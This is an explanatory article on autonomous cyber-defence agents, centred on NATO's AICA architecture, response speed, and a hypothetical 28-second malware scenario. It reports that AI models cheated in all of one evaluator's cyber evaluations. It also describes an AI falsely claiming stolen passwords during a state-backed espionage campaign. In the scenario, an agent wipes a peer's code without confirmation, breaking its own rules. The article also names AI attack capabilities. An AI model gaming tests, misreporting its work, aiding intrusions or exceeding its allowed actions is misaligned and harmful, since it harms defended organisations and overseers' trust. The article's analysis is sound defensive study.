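# Autonomous cyber-defence agents: how they would observe, decide, learn and be kept from doing harm

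## What is an autonomous cyber-defence agent?

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that observes a computer network or a single device, decides how to respond to hostile activity, and carries out the response without a person approving each step. The response may be small, such as blocking one connection, or drastic, such as deleting a program or isolating a machine. Researchers have proposed such agents for military vehicles, drones, power grids and self-driving cars. The idea took its present form in a NATO research group called IST-152, which began work in 2016.

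### Network defence without an agent

Most organisations split the work of defence between software and people, and the software mainly watches. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of a possible security incident. Sensors on the network's links and small monitoring programs on individual machines record what happens and raise alerts. (Radack calls those monitoring programs "agents", an older use of the word for much simpler software.) Many organisations feed the alerts into security information and event management (SIEM) software, which imports logs from many sources and looks for connections among them. Analysts then investigate whether an alert is real, incident responders choose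 what to do about it, and administrators repair the machines.

Much of what these people hunt is malware, which is software written to do harm, such as worms, spyware and programs that encrypt files for ransom. Malware often arrives on a machine of little value and has to spread from there to a more valuable one. Security specialists call this spread lateral movement. The NATO group's main report, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a military vehicle parked for maintenance. An attacker has planted malware on the diagnostic computer that the maintenance crew plugs in. The malware crosses to the system that steers the vehicle, scans the internal network from there, finds the battle management system and breaks into it, and then tries to break into the radio.

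Containment is any action that stops an intruder from spreading, such as cutting the battle management system off from the vehicle's internal network before the malware reaches the radio. Defenders must then remove the intruder and restore what it damaged. When NIST issued its incident-handling guide in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which replaced that guide, reports that recovery now takes weeks or months in many cases.

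The analysts are there because the sensors make mistakes. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert raised by harmless activity. Radack gives the example of a user who mistypes an address and so tries to connect to a system she has no permission to use. The problem is worst for detectors that flag departures from normal behaviour. These detectors can recognise a new attack, whereas those that compare traffic with signatures of known attacks will miss any attack that has no signature. But *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a workshop that IST-152 held in Prague, notes that detectors of abnormal behaviour often mistake benign traffic for malicious, so an analyst has to go through the alerts.

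### The terms

The architecture report by Kott and colleagues defines an agent as software that resides on one or more computing devices, perceives its environment, and acts on that environment and on itself to pursue its goals. The environment is everything around the agent that it can perceive, including hardware, other software, the enemy's malware, the people who communicate with it, and any other agents within reach.

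A percept is one piece of information the agent receives about this environment, such as the result of a network scan, a change to the file system, or a signal that someone has accessed a fake web page that no honest user would have reason to open. An action is anything the agent can do in response. The report's examples include checking the integrity of files, running a suspicious program in an isolated space to see how it behaves, and planting a fake password file that sets off an alarm when somebody reads it. Sending a message to a person is also an action.

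The state, or world state, is the full set of values of the environment's attributes. The agent never observes all of it. In the parked vehicle, the state includes malware running in the steering system, but no percept reports it. The agents on board have to infer the malware from an unexpected port scan (a series of probes for open network services) and, later, a configuration file that changed outside any scheduled maintenance.

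A plan is a sequence of actions, or a branching graph of them, that the agent generates to move the environment from its present state to a better one. It may leave some decisions until the agent has observed more, and may limit when each action can happen. A policy is the rule, written or learned, by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action. The agent makes a plan for its current situation, whereas its policy covers every situation it might meet, even if only with a crude default. In the book chapter *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) expects an agent to deliberate over plans when it has time and otherwise to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules, which are the most basic form of policy.

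Most experiments in later sections obtain the agent's policy in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to collect more of a numerical reward. In a language-model agent, decisions come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can call software tools to carry them out. The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) is a language-model agent. It checks logs and network traffic at intervals for signs of an attack, such as failed logins, and the language model picks a response: adding a firewall rule, killing a process, changing passwords, isolating a machine or setting up a decoy. The choice is partly random, so the same alert may get a different response another time.

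### From fixed rules to planning

Plenty of software already acts without asking anyone. An antivirus program quarantines a file that matches a known signature. An intrusion prevention system detects suspected intrusions and can block them, following settings that an administrator has chosen for each type of alert. Playbooks are a step more advanced. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) describes them as programs that lay out a workflow of relatively simple actions. A playbook might disable an account, block an address and open a ticket for an analyst within seconds, but a person wrote that sequence in advance for a kind of incident they foresaw.

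*Cyber Autonomy* (2020) sorts security tools into four phases of maturity and places the products of its day in Phase 2, the automation of workflows. It puts a few products sold as artificial intelligence at the very start of Phase 3, where autonomous operation begins. In the Prague workshop report, Kott and colleagues describe the same scale, from preprogrammed agents that respond to specified stimuli with preset actions to systems that plan and learn. They treat capability as a sum of several properties, including intelligence, awareness, connectedness, autonomy and adaptability.

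A system can have one of these properties without the other, so the scale is less tidy than it looks. Antivirus quarantine is highly autonomous, since nobody approves each deletion, but it involves no planning. Conversely, a system might reason at length about an intrusion and then only email its advice to an analyst. An autonomous cyber-defence agent in the NATO group's sense has to work out a response that nobody scripted for the occasion and then carry it out itself.

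Existing tools do take some actions, as the antivirus example shows, so the blunter account of the difference in *Doers, Not Watchers* (Kott and Theron, 2020) is false if taken literally. It says that existing tools monitor, detect, classify and issue alerts, perhaps even learn while doing so, "But they don't act." Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, who led much of this work, conceded three years later that today's tools are doers in some respects, because they stop suspicious packets and connections and remove or quarantine suspected malware. But when a capable intruder is still inside and still adapting, the tools he had in view do seem to do little to weigh options, carry out a response of several steps, or bring a damaged system back into service, and people do that work instead.

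### Where the idea came from

NATO's Science and Technology Organization launched the IST-152 group, "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience", in September 2016. Its members came from defence laboratories, universities and companies in several NATO countries. They narrowed the problem to a single military platform (a vehicle, a ship, a drone) on which malware has compromised one or more computers, or defenders suspect it has. In this scenario, communications are poor because the enemy is jamming them or the platform is keeping radio silence, and nobody on board has the skill or time to fight malware.

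In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) reserved agents for weapon systems, communication systems, the machinery that runs a ship, and command systems in combat. They left office systems, and command systems in peacetime, to the usual sensors, SIEM software and human operations centres.

The workshop took place in Prague on 18–20 October 2017, and its participants settled on eight questions that have organised the subject since:

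- In what computing and tactical environments would the agent operate?
- What data could it observe?
- What actions could it take?
- How would it plan a complex course of action?
- Would it learn from experience, and how?
- How would it work with people?
- How can its designers make sure that it takes no undesirable destructive action?
- Can a simple example help people to picture it?

The group designed an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA, with five functions, from sensing to learning. It presented the design as a reference architecture, a common blueprint for different builders, partly so that agents bought by different NATO countries could cooperate. As of Release 2.0, dated September 2019, the group knew of no existing agent with the capabilities it described.

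An international working group formed to continue work on AICA beyond the NATO project. Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) presented *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* at a first conference on such agents, in Paris in March 2021. The following year, a prototype was used in Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber-defence exercise in Estonia. Argonne National Laboratory, the US government laboratory that built it, reports that six teams had to keep the computers and power grid of an imaginary military base running while they attacked one another, and that three of the teams had the prototype. All six kept their grids online, so that outcome cannot show whether the prototype helped. The prototype took little action itself in this exercise. The laboratory says it collected data, mapped how attacks, traffic and target systems were related, and advised its users on what to do next.

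### Hunting malware and fixing flaws

Kott and colleagues say AICA's purpose is to find and defeat enemy malware. They distinguish this from finding and repairing vulnerabilities in friendly software, which Mayhem and other systems did without human help in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). People who hear of autonomous cyber defence often think first of that competition.

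Other work uses the term more loosely. *Cyber Autonomy* focuses on finding and patching flaws automatically, with deception and shifting network layouts as complements. Patching closes a hole, ideally before anyone has come through it, but does nothing by itself about an intruder who is already inside. AICA's designers assume that the intruder is inside and that the agent will usually have failed to keep it out. The risks also differ. A bad patch can break a program, but its makers can often test it on a copy first, whereas an agent fighting live malware has to act on a machine while people are using it.

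### The agent may break what it defends

To remove malware, the agent may have to delete or quarantine software based on its inference about the computer's state, which may be wrong. Kott and colleagues write that nobody can guarantee that the agent's actions will preserve the functions and data of friendly computers. An action might "break" the machine, disable important software, or corrupt or delete data. Their design confines destructive actions to the computer on which the agent resides and subjects them to rules of engagement, which are standing orders on which actions the agent may take, against what and under which conditions. These measures limit the damage from a mistake but don't make one less likely. A false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time when one is in the loop, but an agent acting without an analyst can disable a working machine in response.

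The 2019 architecture report justifies this risk on military grounds, because the harm the agent might do has to be weighed against the death or destruction the enemy will cause if the agent does nothing. By 2023 Kott had extended the idea to self-driving cars and industrial robots. He weighs the risk more generally against the losses that might follow if the agent does not act, and admits that this answer is not fully comforting. How comforting it is depends on where the agent runs. In a vehicle under fire, with malware about to take over the controls, even an error-prone agent may be better than none. In a hospital or a power company, where an ordinary day brings false alarms and no intruder, the same agent could easily do more damage than the attacks it was meant to stop.

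## When is a person too slow to respond?

In the Prague workshop report, Kott and colleagues called for agents that react "far faster than human reaction time", before malware can do major damage or destroy the agents themselves. Whether defence needs that speed depends on how long attacks take and how long people take to respond. The NATO group also wanted autonomy because sometimes there is nobody to ask. These two reasons usually appear together, but they require different agents. If people are slow, the agent has to hold the attacker off until someone can take over, whereas if nobody is available, it may have to handle the whole attack itself, including repairs.

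### The argument from speed

The most vivid cases are physical. In his 2023 chapter, Kott describes criminals or pranksters taking control of a speeding car or a plane in flight, and says the response must come within seconds or less. No incident team can act that quickly. Measured attack times, by contrast, come mostly from ordinary organisations' networks and from companies that sell protection for them.

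One of these companies, CrowdStrike, tracks "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and lateral movement to another system. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025, 65 per cent faster than the year before, and the fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) cites company figures showing that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion. CrowdStrike is a security vendor and benefits commercially from alarming figures. Breakout time also covers only the intruder's first move to another system, which may still be a long way from anything valuable.

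*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, looks at break-ins where one criminal group gets in and hands its access to another. The median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The figure measures how soon the second group could start work, not how soon it did any harm. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Still, an analyst who leaves a routine malware alert until the afternoon is taking a bigger risk than in 2022.

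Mandiant's cases also include very slow intrusions. Median dwell time, the time an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, each with a median of 122 days. Intruders using the Brickstorm backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. Responding a few seconds faster hardly matters when a spy has been inside for four months. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in only 52 per cent of the investigations. In the rest, an agent would have helped only by noticing what existing sensors missed, and espionage groups often hide on routers and similar devices that can't run ordinary security software.

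Minutes matter most in ransomware attacks, because delay does more harm when the intruder is heading for the backups. Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups systematically targeted backups, login services and the software that manages virtual machines, which left victims to pay the ransom or rebuild their systems.

None of these figures measures how long defenders take to make a decision. Dwell time ends when somebody detects the intruder, before anyone decides how to respond. NIST's recovery times, which run from days to months, include all the rebuilding, so the decision to cut off a machine could have taken two minutes or two days. The vendors' figures make it plausible that some attacks spread before a person has finished reading the alert, but they don't show how often a person who read it promptly would have been too late.

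### How fast are attacks run by AI?

Some evidence on how quickly people can decide comes from an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese state-sponsored used the company's Claude Code software against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and at peak it sustained several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the serious steps, such as using stolen passwords to move deeper into a network.

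The attack took hours, even at several operations per second. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the human review took five to twenty minutes. The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

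A defender who noticed the scanning early would have had time to consult somebody. If the attackers could approve a step within minutes from a prepared summary, an analyst could perhaps approve a containment about as quickly. But the analyst's task is harder, because the attackers did not have to pick one real report out of many false alarms. The comparison may also not hold for long, since attackers who come to trust the AI more can stop reviewing its work.

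The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested attacks that run without human approvals. It uses cyber ranges, which are test networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, which focuses on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network takeover in 3 of 10 attempts.

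AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack on the company network. It doesn't report how long the models took, so the results show that an AI can complete an attack alone but not how quickly. The conditions were also easy, because the attacker started with access to a small, undefended network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that useful tests now probably need active defenders. AISI plans to add them, but the posts it had listed by late October 2026 include no results from a defended range. One of those posts reports that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about success rates.

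AI-run attacks can also be long. *Introducing SOLVE+*, by the AI-testing company Irregular, mentions a swarm of agents that sustained an intrusion for several days. Against a defended network, an AI attacker may have to slow down to avoid detection, as human spies do, or it may rush if it can finish before anyone reacts. The tests so far can't show which it will do.

### The argument from absence

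How quickly people can respond doesn't matter if the agent can't reach them. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) bases the case for an autonomous agent partly on the NATO group's assumption of jamming and radio silence. A platform that starts with a good link may also soon lose it. Kott's 2023 chapter notes that one of the first things sophisticated malware may do is cut or fake communications with a remote monitoring centre. Faking them is arguably worse, because staff at the centre may keep trusting reassuring reports from a vehicle that malware already controls.

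Kott adds that there are too few cyber experts for the growing number of systems that need defending, and that a self-driving car has no defender on board by design. These absences are easier to remedy than one caused by jamming, which cuts off the expert however much the owner spends, whereas a car manufacturer could pay for a larger remote centre, up to a point. In practice, a shortage of experts more often makes them slow to respond than unreachable, because each alert waits in a longer queue.

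In the workshop report, the agent turns to a person only if it has a link and enough time, and otherwise skips that step. A separate proposal in the report makes the agent's freedom depend on how much the platform may transmit. Some responses would be reflexes that the operator can't override and may not hear about. Others would follow a default that the operator knows in advance. But a response that depends on outside information has no default, so an agent that is cut off would have to leave the decision unmade until the information arrives, as a crew would wait for satellite data before firing at a target over the horizon.

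### An office, a vehicle and a drone

Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar, who wrote the workshop report's section on environments, list five factors that limit what an agent can do.

An agent in a building can expect enough power, computing capacity and connectivity, and is limited mainly by the state of machine learning. On a mobile platform, power, computing capacity and connectivity are all scarce, and the agent's actions can have physical effects. Thomas and Drašar also expect a mobile agent to sit at one central point, because officials would find it hard to certify intelligent software in every subsystem. From there, it would have less direct access to the parts of the vehicle that malware may have infected.

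Where a system can kill, Thomas and Drašar would either scrutinise the agent much more tightly or restrict its actions. A person could keep the final say over lethal decisions, or designers could physically separate the weapons from everything the agent controls. The more critical the system, meaning the worse the consequences if it fails, the stronger the proof needed that the agent will behave as intended. Thomas and Drašar suggest formal limits on the agent's behaviour, exhaustive testing, or several agents that vote on the next action. Voting needs extra computing power, which a small platform may not have.

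Poor connectivity cuts the agent off from other agents and distant computers as well as from people. Limited power and processing restrict how much it can work out for itself. Kott's 2018 article rules out sending the hard calculations to a data centre, because the enemy will interfere with the link. A language-model agent that relies on a remote model would therefore lose its ability to decide at the same time as it lost contact with its human supervisor.

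Applied to three typical cases, the factors come out roughly like this:

| | Office network | Crewed military vehicle | Drone out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Fixed site | Moves; a wrong action may affect steering | Flies; a wrong action may bring it down |
| Lethality | Normally none | High if armed | High if armed |
| Criticality | Low for a laptop, high for a hospital's records | High in combat | High in flight |
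| Connectivity | Usually good | Intermittent | None for now |
| Power and processing | Ample | Limited | Very limited |
| Who can be asked | An analyst, perhaps after a delay | The crew, about the mission | Nobody |

In the office, an agent is useful almost entirely because it responds faster than a person and covers the nights and weekends when a small organisation has no analyst on duty. The vehicle is an intermediate case. Its crew probably can't tell whether a process is malicious, but they can say whether they could manage without the battle management system for the next few minutes, which may be the most useful information for the agent.

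The drone has the strongest case for an autonomous defender, but the least capacity to run a good one. The workshop was generally enthusiastic about such agents, but Thomas and Drašar are more doubtful here. They consider it debatable whether an agent is worth the extra training, procedures and certification if the system works in an unreliable environment and needs either stable communications for quick decisions or accurate decisions under all conditions. A simple agent that needs no communications link avoids part of this objection, but it still has to be accurate.

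### When something simpler will do

Fixed rules can respond to a fast attack, so speed alone doesn't justify an intelligent defender. Intrusion prevention systems already block connections without waiting for a person, and a rule an administrator wrote last year can fire well within 27 seconds. AICA's design also includes condition-action rules as a fallback. The less time there is to respond, the less an agent's ability to reason can contribute, so the need for extreme speed is a reason to write good rules.

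Rules work badly, though, when the intruder looks like an employee. CrowdStrike says that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as intruders used valid passwords and approved connections. A rule strict enough to stop them all would also lock out many staff. A person or a program therefore has to judge whether each login is genuine, using details such as the machine and the time of day.

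A short, reversible containment can often postpone that judgement. Software can isolate a suspicious laptop for fifteen minutes while an analyst checks it, and a false alarm loses one person fifteen minutes of work. Against an intruder who needs 29 minutes to spread, that may be all the autonomy the office requires. Kott's 2023 chapter accepts a similar division of labour. A competent remote centre may well be more capable than the agent, so the agent is useful when the centre can't act quickly enough or malware has taken over the link. The two need a clear protocol for handing control back and forth. For slow intrusions, better detection would help more than automated response. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, lists automated response as one of three uses of AI for defenders, alongside hardening systems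 and improving detection and investigation.

Pausing a suspicious machine becomes disruptive when it is a hospital's records server, or when forty laptops look suspicious at once and isolating them all would amount to an outage. These are the office decisions that seem to need autonomous judgement. If an intruder with stolen passwords is minutes from the backups and nobody is on duty, the agent must choose which accounts and machines to cut off. Removing the malware and rebuilding can wait until morning. In the vehicle, the agent must also judge which systems to disconnect, but the crew can veto disconnecting one they need. On the drone, the agent must both disconnect and repair systems, unless the designers settle for a cruder rule, such as flying home when in doubt. That rule works only if the malware hasn't affected the navigation system.

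## What are the parts of such an agent, and how do they work together during an attack?

To cut off the right machine in time, an agent has to notice the intruder, work out which systems it has reached, weigh the possible responses, carry one out and check that it worked. AICA, the NATO group's design, divides this work among five functions that share a store of knowledge. Kott and colleagues derived this layout from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, and they call the layout an initial assumption. It defines the functions and the information that passes between them, but doesn't specify most of the methods.

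### The five functions and what they know

**Sensing and world-state identification** uses raw data to identify what is happening. Sensing collects data from the defended computer, its surroundings and the agent itself, puts them into a common format and removes duplicates. World-state identification compares the processed data with stored patterns, and can request more if the comparison is inconclusive. When it finds an anomaly or a risk, it sends a description of the problem to the planner.

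**Planning and action selection** turns that description into a plan. The planner searches the agent's repertoire of actions and proposes one or more responses. The selector checks these proposals against the agent's goals and practical constraints, such as how the machine is configured. It also drops steps that don't fit the situation and adds precautions, which might include backing up a file before deleting it.

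The agent uses its **collaboration and negotiation** component when it can't reach a satisfactory answer alone or when a plan needs outside help. The component sends selected data to other agents, to a command node (the computer or centre that manages the agents) or to a person, and returns the agreed result.

**Action execution** runs the steps of the chosen plan in order, with the powers of a system administrator, and monitors the results. **Learning** uses feedback on those results and on the agent's own functioning to update the stored knowledge.

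That knowledge is of four kinds. The world model describes the agent, the system it defends, their surroundings and the known threats, in both normal and degraded condition. For a vehicle, it might include a list of the connections the onboard computers normally make. The current state and history record how far the present situation departs from the normal one, along with earlier states and the effects of earlier actions. The world dynamics describe how one state leads to another, with a confidence estimate for each prediction. One entry might be that closing a certain network port also shuts down an internal communication system. The goals are what the agent is trying to preserve, such as the crew's safety or the integrity of the vehicle's data, and their relative importance can change during a mission.

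A gap in any of these can cause harm even if every function works as designed. An agent whose world model omits the mechanics' diagnostic computer may treat routine maintenance as an attack. If the entry about the port is missing, the agent may close the port to stop an intruder and also cut off the crew's communications. Kott and colleagues think a baseline of normal behaviour is attainable for most army systems because their operating parameters are precisely defined. They are less sure about the world dynamics, which could need more memory and computing power than a small platform has. For a vehicle, they suggest storing only the model, the current state and the history, and working out the dynamics from these as needed.

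### Twenty-eight seconds of a hypothetical attack

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes how such an agent might fight malware on a battlefield network of small devices, such as Android phones. The NATO group reprinted the scenario as an appendix, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". The attack and its timings are hypothetical, and the timings illustrate the flow of events, not the speed of any real hardware or software.

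Agent Blue-17 defends one device, and its peers Blue-19 and Blue-23 defend two others. Blue-C2 is their command node, and Red-35 is the enemy's malware. De Lucia and colleagues don't label the steps by function, so the last column below is an interpretation.

| Seconds from start | What happens | Function at work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 starts monitoring network traffic and scanning logs | Sensing |
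| 0.1 | Red-35 gets into the device, and Blue-17 doesn't notice | Sensing |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins its work; Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and infers a probable compromise | World-state identification |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 contacts Blue-C2 | Collaboration |
| 3 | With no answer from Blue-C2, Blue-17 contacts Blue-19 and Blue-23 | Collaboration |
| 5 | Both peers receive the message | Collaboration |
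| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting and chooses another course of action | Planning and action selection |
| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications | Action execution |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23, and Blue-17 judges it invalid | Collaboration, then world-state identification |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code | Action execution |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself to Blue-23's device | Action execution |

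Blue-17 misses the break-in and detects only what the malware does next, so it has inferred an attack but has no proof. If the suspicious program is harmless, every later step against it responds to a false alarm. De Lucia and colleagues warn that a false alarm in a military setting could block a legitimate message that the mission depends on.

Blue-17 therefore asks for confirmation before doing anything destructive. It waits just under three seconds for the command node to answer and another seven for its peers, while Red-35 carries on. This takes up nearly ten of Blue-17's first twelve seconds, although the agent is meant to react faster than any person. A shorter wait would let it stop the malware sooner but leave less chance of catching a mistake. Designers would have to set these limits in advance, and the scenario describes the wait as reasonable without giving any other basis for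 choosing them. If no answer comes, Blue-17 can't tell whether its peers never received the message, are slow to reply, or have been compromised.

At 12 seconds, Blue-17 isolates Red-35 in a honeypot, a decoy environment where the agent can watch what the malware tries to do. It chooses isolation because it has little confidence in its detection. This looks sensible because, if the alarm is false, the program remains intact and somebody can restore it, though its temporary loss of connections may still hurt the mission.

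The handling of Blue-23 is much harder to defend. Blue-23's reply carries a digital signature, a code computed with a secret key that lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The signature is invalid, so Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 *may* be compromised. In the commentary on the next step, Blue-17 "has discovered" that Blue-23 is compromised, although no new evidence has arrived. This time Blue-17 doesn't ask Blue-19 or the command node for confirmation.

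An invalid signature could have causes other than malware taking over Blue-23. The enemy is interfering with communications, so the message may have arrived damaged, or someone who doesn't control Blue-23 may have forged it. Malware that had taken over Blue-23 might even have been able to use its key to sign correctly. If Blue-17 is wrong, it has removed a healthy defender, and possibly everything that defender had learned about its device. The replacement is a fresh copy with Blue-17's initial state, so it would also have any flaw built into Blue-17.

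The action also conflicts with the NATO group's own rule that an agent may take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, because Blue-17 wipes a friendly agent on another device. This is the harshest action in the scenario, and the malware only ends up in a decoy. The group lets an agent copy itself to another friendly computer under exceptional and well-specified conditions, but the scenario doesn't specify any.

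The timeline has no separate learning step. De Lucia and colleagues suggest rewarding Blue-17 afterwards for defeating Red-35, but note that it might wrongly learn that contacting the command node is a waste of time.

### Checking that an action worked

The architecture includes two checks after each action that the 28-second timeline leaves out. One of them, execution monitoring, establishes whether the action was "done", "not done" or "wrongly done", and any result except "done" calls for an adjustment. Kott and colleagues want the agent to learn why an action failed. If it can't delete a file, it should find out whether the file is protected or doesn't exist, because a protected file may need a different method and a missing one may mean that the malware has moved.

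They also want each action to be atomic, meaning that either all of its operations complete or none do. This should prevent a deletion from stopping halfway and leaving part of a program behind. A plan can still fail partway through, though. If the third of four actions fails, the first two have already changed the computer.

Effects monitoring checks whether an action changed the environment as intended. When the execution function launches a plan, it specifies what sensing should watch, and the agent compares the resulting observations with the intended effect. Kott and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an unexpected file, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. The agent then observes traffic associated with the enemy's command system. Execution monitoring would report the deletion as a success, although the intruder is evidently still active.

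In the 28-second scenario, both checks would fit naturally between 12 and 23 seconds. Execution monitoring would confirm that the block on Red-35's communications was in place. Effects monitoring would look for malicious traffic still getting through and legitimate traffic that had stopped. The same checks would matter after 28.3 seconds. De Lucia and colleagues simply state that Blue-23 is no longer infected, but a cautious agent would test whether the replacement was running and whether the device still worked.

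If either check finds a problem, the agent can carry out the action differently or ask for a new plan. If it can't adjust, perhaps because doing so would be unsafe, it turns to other agents, the command node or a person. To keep a plan up to date, the selector can send only the first action, and the planner then revises the rest based on what happened. The agent can instead run the whole plan straight through, but then the planner can't refine it along the way. Release 2.0 leaves the details of changing a plan during execution to later research, which is a serious omission because the design is meant to fight malware that adapts.

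Effects monitoring also depends on knowing what caused a change. Traffic may stop because the block worked, because the enemy is jamming the radio, or because the malware has gone quiet to avoid detection. The agent can look for side effects only where it expects them or where its general sensing reaches. If an entry is missing from the world dynamics, the agent can therefore make a mistake and be less likely to notice it.

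### One agent, a master or a group of equals

A single agent can perform all the same functions, or several agents can divide them. A single agent needs the least coordination because it can act without waiting for other agents. But if malware disables it, the system has no autonomous defender left.

In a master-client design, agents on the various subsystems send data to one master, which evaluates the data and gives orders. Coordination takes fairly little effort because only the master decides, but the clients need a working connection to it. The master is again a single point of failure. Kott and colleagues allow the clients to be either simple scripts or full copies of the master, and somebody or something can activate a full copy if the master fails. Full copies use more memory and computing power, and they need a reliable way to tell a failed master from a broken connection.

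A group of equal agents doesn't depend on a master, so if the network breaks apart, each agent can go on protecting its own part. But the agents have to keep communicating, share a picture of the situation and agree on who does what. In the parked vehicle, for instance, the agent in the steering system warns the others about the port scan. By the time the malware reaches the radio, the agent there is already refusing configuration changes made without special privileges, so the attempt to hijack a channel fails.

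Blue-17 and its peers are also equals, but they fare less well. Blue-17 keeps defending its device after losing contact, as the layout is meant to ensure, but only after waiting seven seconds for its peers. Once it suspects Blue-23, no authority within reach can settle which of the two is at fault, so the agent that acts first wins.

Kott and colleagues also consider a society of specialists, in which one agent senses, another plans and another executes. This seems the least attractive layout for a platform under attack, because losing any one specialist can interrupt the response and the heavy traffic among them might reveal their presence to the malware. The group recommends no particular layout, since the choice depends on the system's structure, security classification, computing capacity and budget. For a vehicle with a handful of computers on one internal network, a master with full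 copies in reserve looks like a reasonable compromise, at least while that network keeps working.

### What the 2021 prototype built

The international working group that took over AICA spent 2021 building a first implementation called AICAproto21. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a self-contained demonstration assembled from open-source software. Each component ran in a container, a package holding a program and what it needs to run. The prototype could respond to signs of an attack with a defensive action. It covered few scenarios because the group put most of its effort into the framework that connects the parts.

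The prototype left out knowledge representation and automated reasoning, which Blakely and colleagues call computational intelligence. These would let an agent model its world and think through the consequences of an action. AICAproto21 therefore showed that software could connect an alarm to a response within an AICA-style framework, but it didn't test whether an agent could make judgements like Blue-17's, such as whether a bad signature comes from a compromised neighbour or a poor radio link.

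The containers made the prototype easy to scale and probably easy to move between types of computer. But running several at once may put a heavy load on the host, which is a problem for the drones and weapons platforms that AICA is meant to protect. Blakely and colleagues don't settle whether a single program written from scratch would save enough resources to justify the extra work. They also had difficulty finding a general way to connect the framework to varied outside systems. Any agent that deals with a command node, peers and unfamiliar equipment would need one.

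*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a prototype used in the 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise, based on the teams' own reports and how long the systems stayed up. It identified automated responses and interaction with operators as areas for further work.

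## What can the agent observe, and how sure can it be that it sees an attack?

Like Blue-17, most agents would have to infer an attack from indirect evidence, because the few traces an intruder leaves in their data are mixed with far more traces of ordinary work.

### Five kinds of data

In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Markus Kont and Alex Poylisher sort the data an agent could use into network traffic, event logs, hardware measurements, operating-system traces, and high-level inputs such as mission goals.

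An agent can record summaries of network traffic, which show which machines connected and how much data passed, or it can capture the packets themselves. Either would show a vehicle's steering system suddenly contacting its battle management system. An attacker's orders to malware are much harder to spot. Kont and Poylisher describe the connections that carry them as often disguised and nearly identical to regular background traffic. Encryption also hides the packets' contents, so a detector may have to judge a connection by features that remain visible, such as the settings the two machines use to negotiate the encryption.

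Programs keep event logs of activity such as logins, commands and access to confidential files. A run of failed logins stands out in these logs, but an intruder with a stolen password produces an ordinary successful login. Logs also omit anything the software wasn't configured to record.

Hardware measurements include processor use, temperature, voltage, battery level and GPS position. High processor use on an otherwise idle machine might come from an intruder's cryptocurrency miner or from an update being installed. A backdoor waiting for instructions hardly affects these readings.

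Operating-system traces are usually more detailed. They show which process started which, what files each process opened and what addresses it contacted. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mining attack on more than 2,000 cloud machines. The attacker made a database run commands, download malware and schedule it to run again, and traces can capture all of those steps. But the attacker also ran code in memory. Code run this way can hide inside existing processes and suppress the records that a trace depends on.

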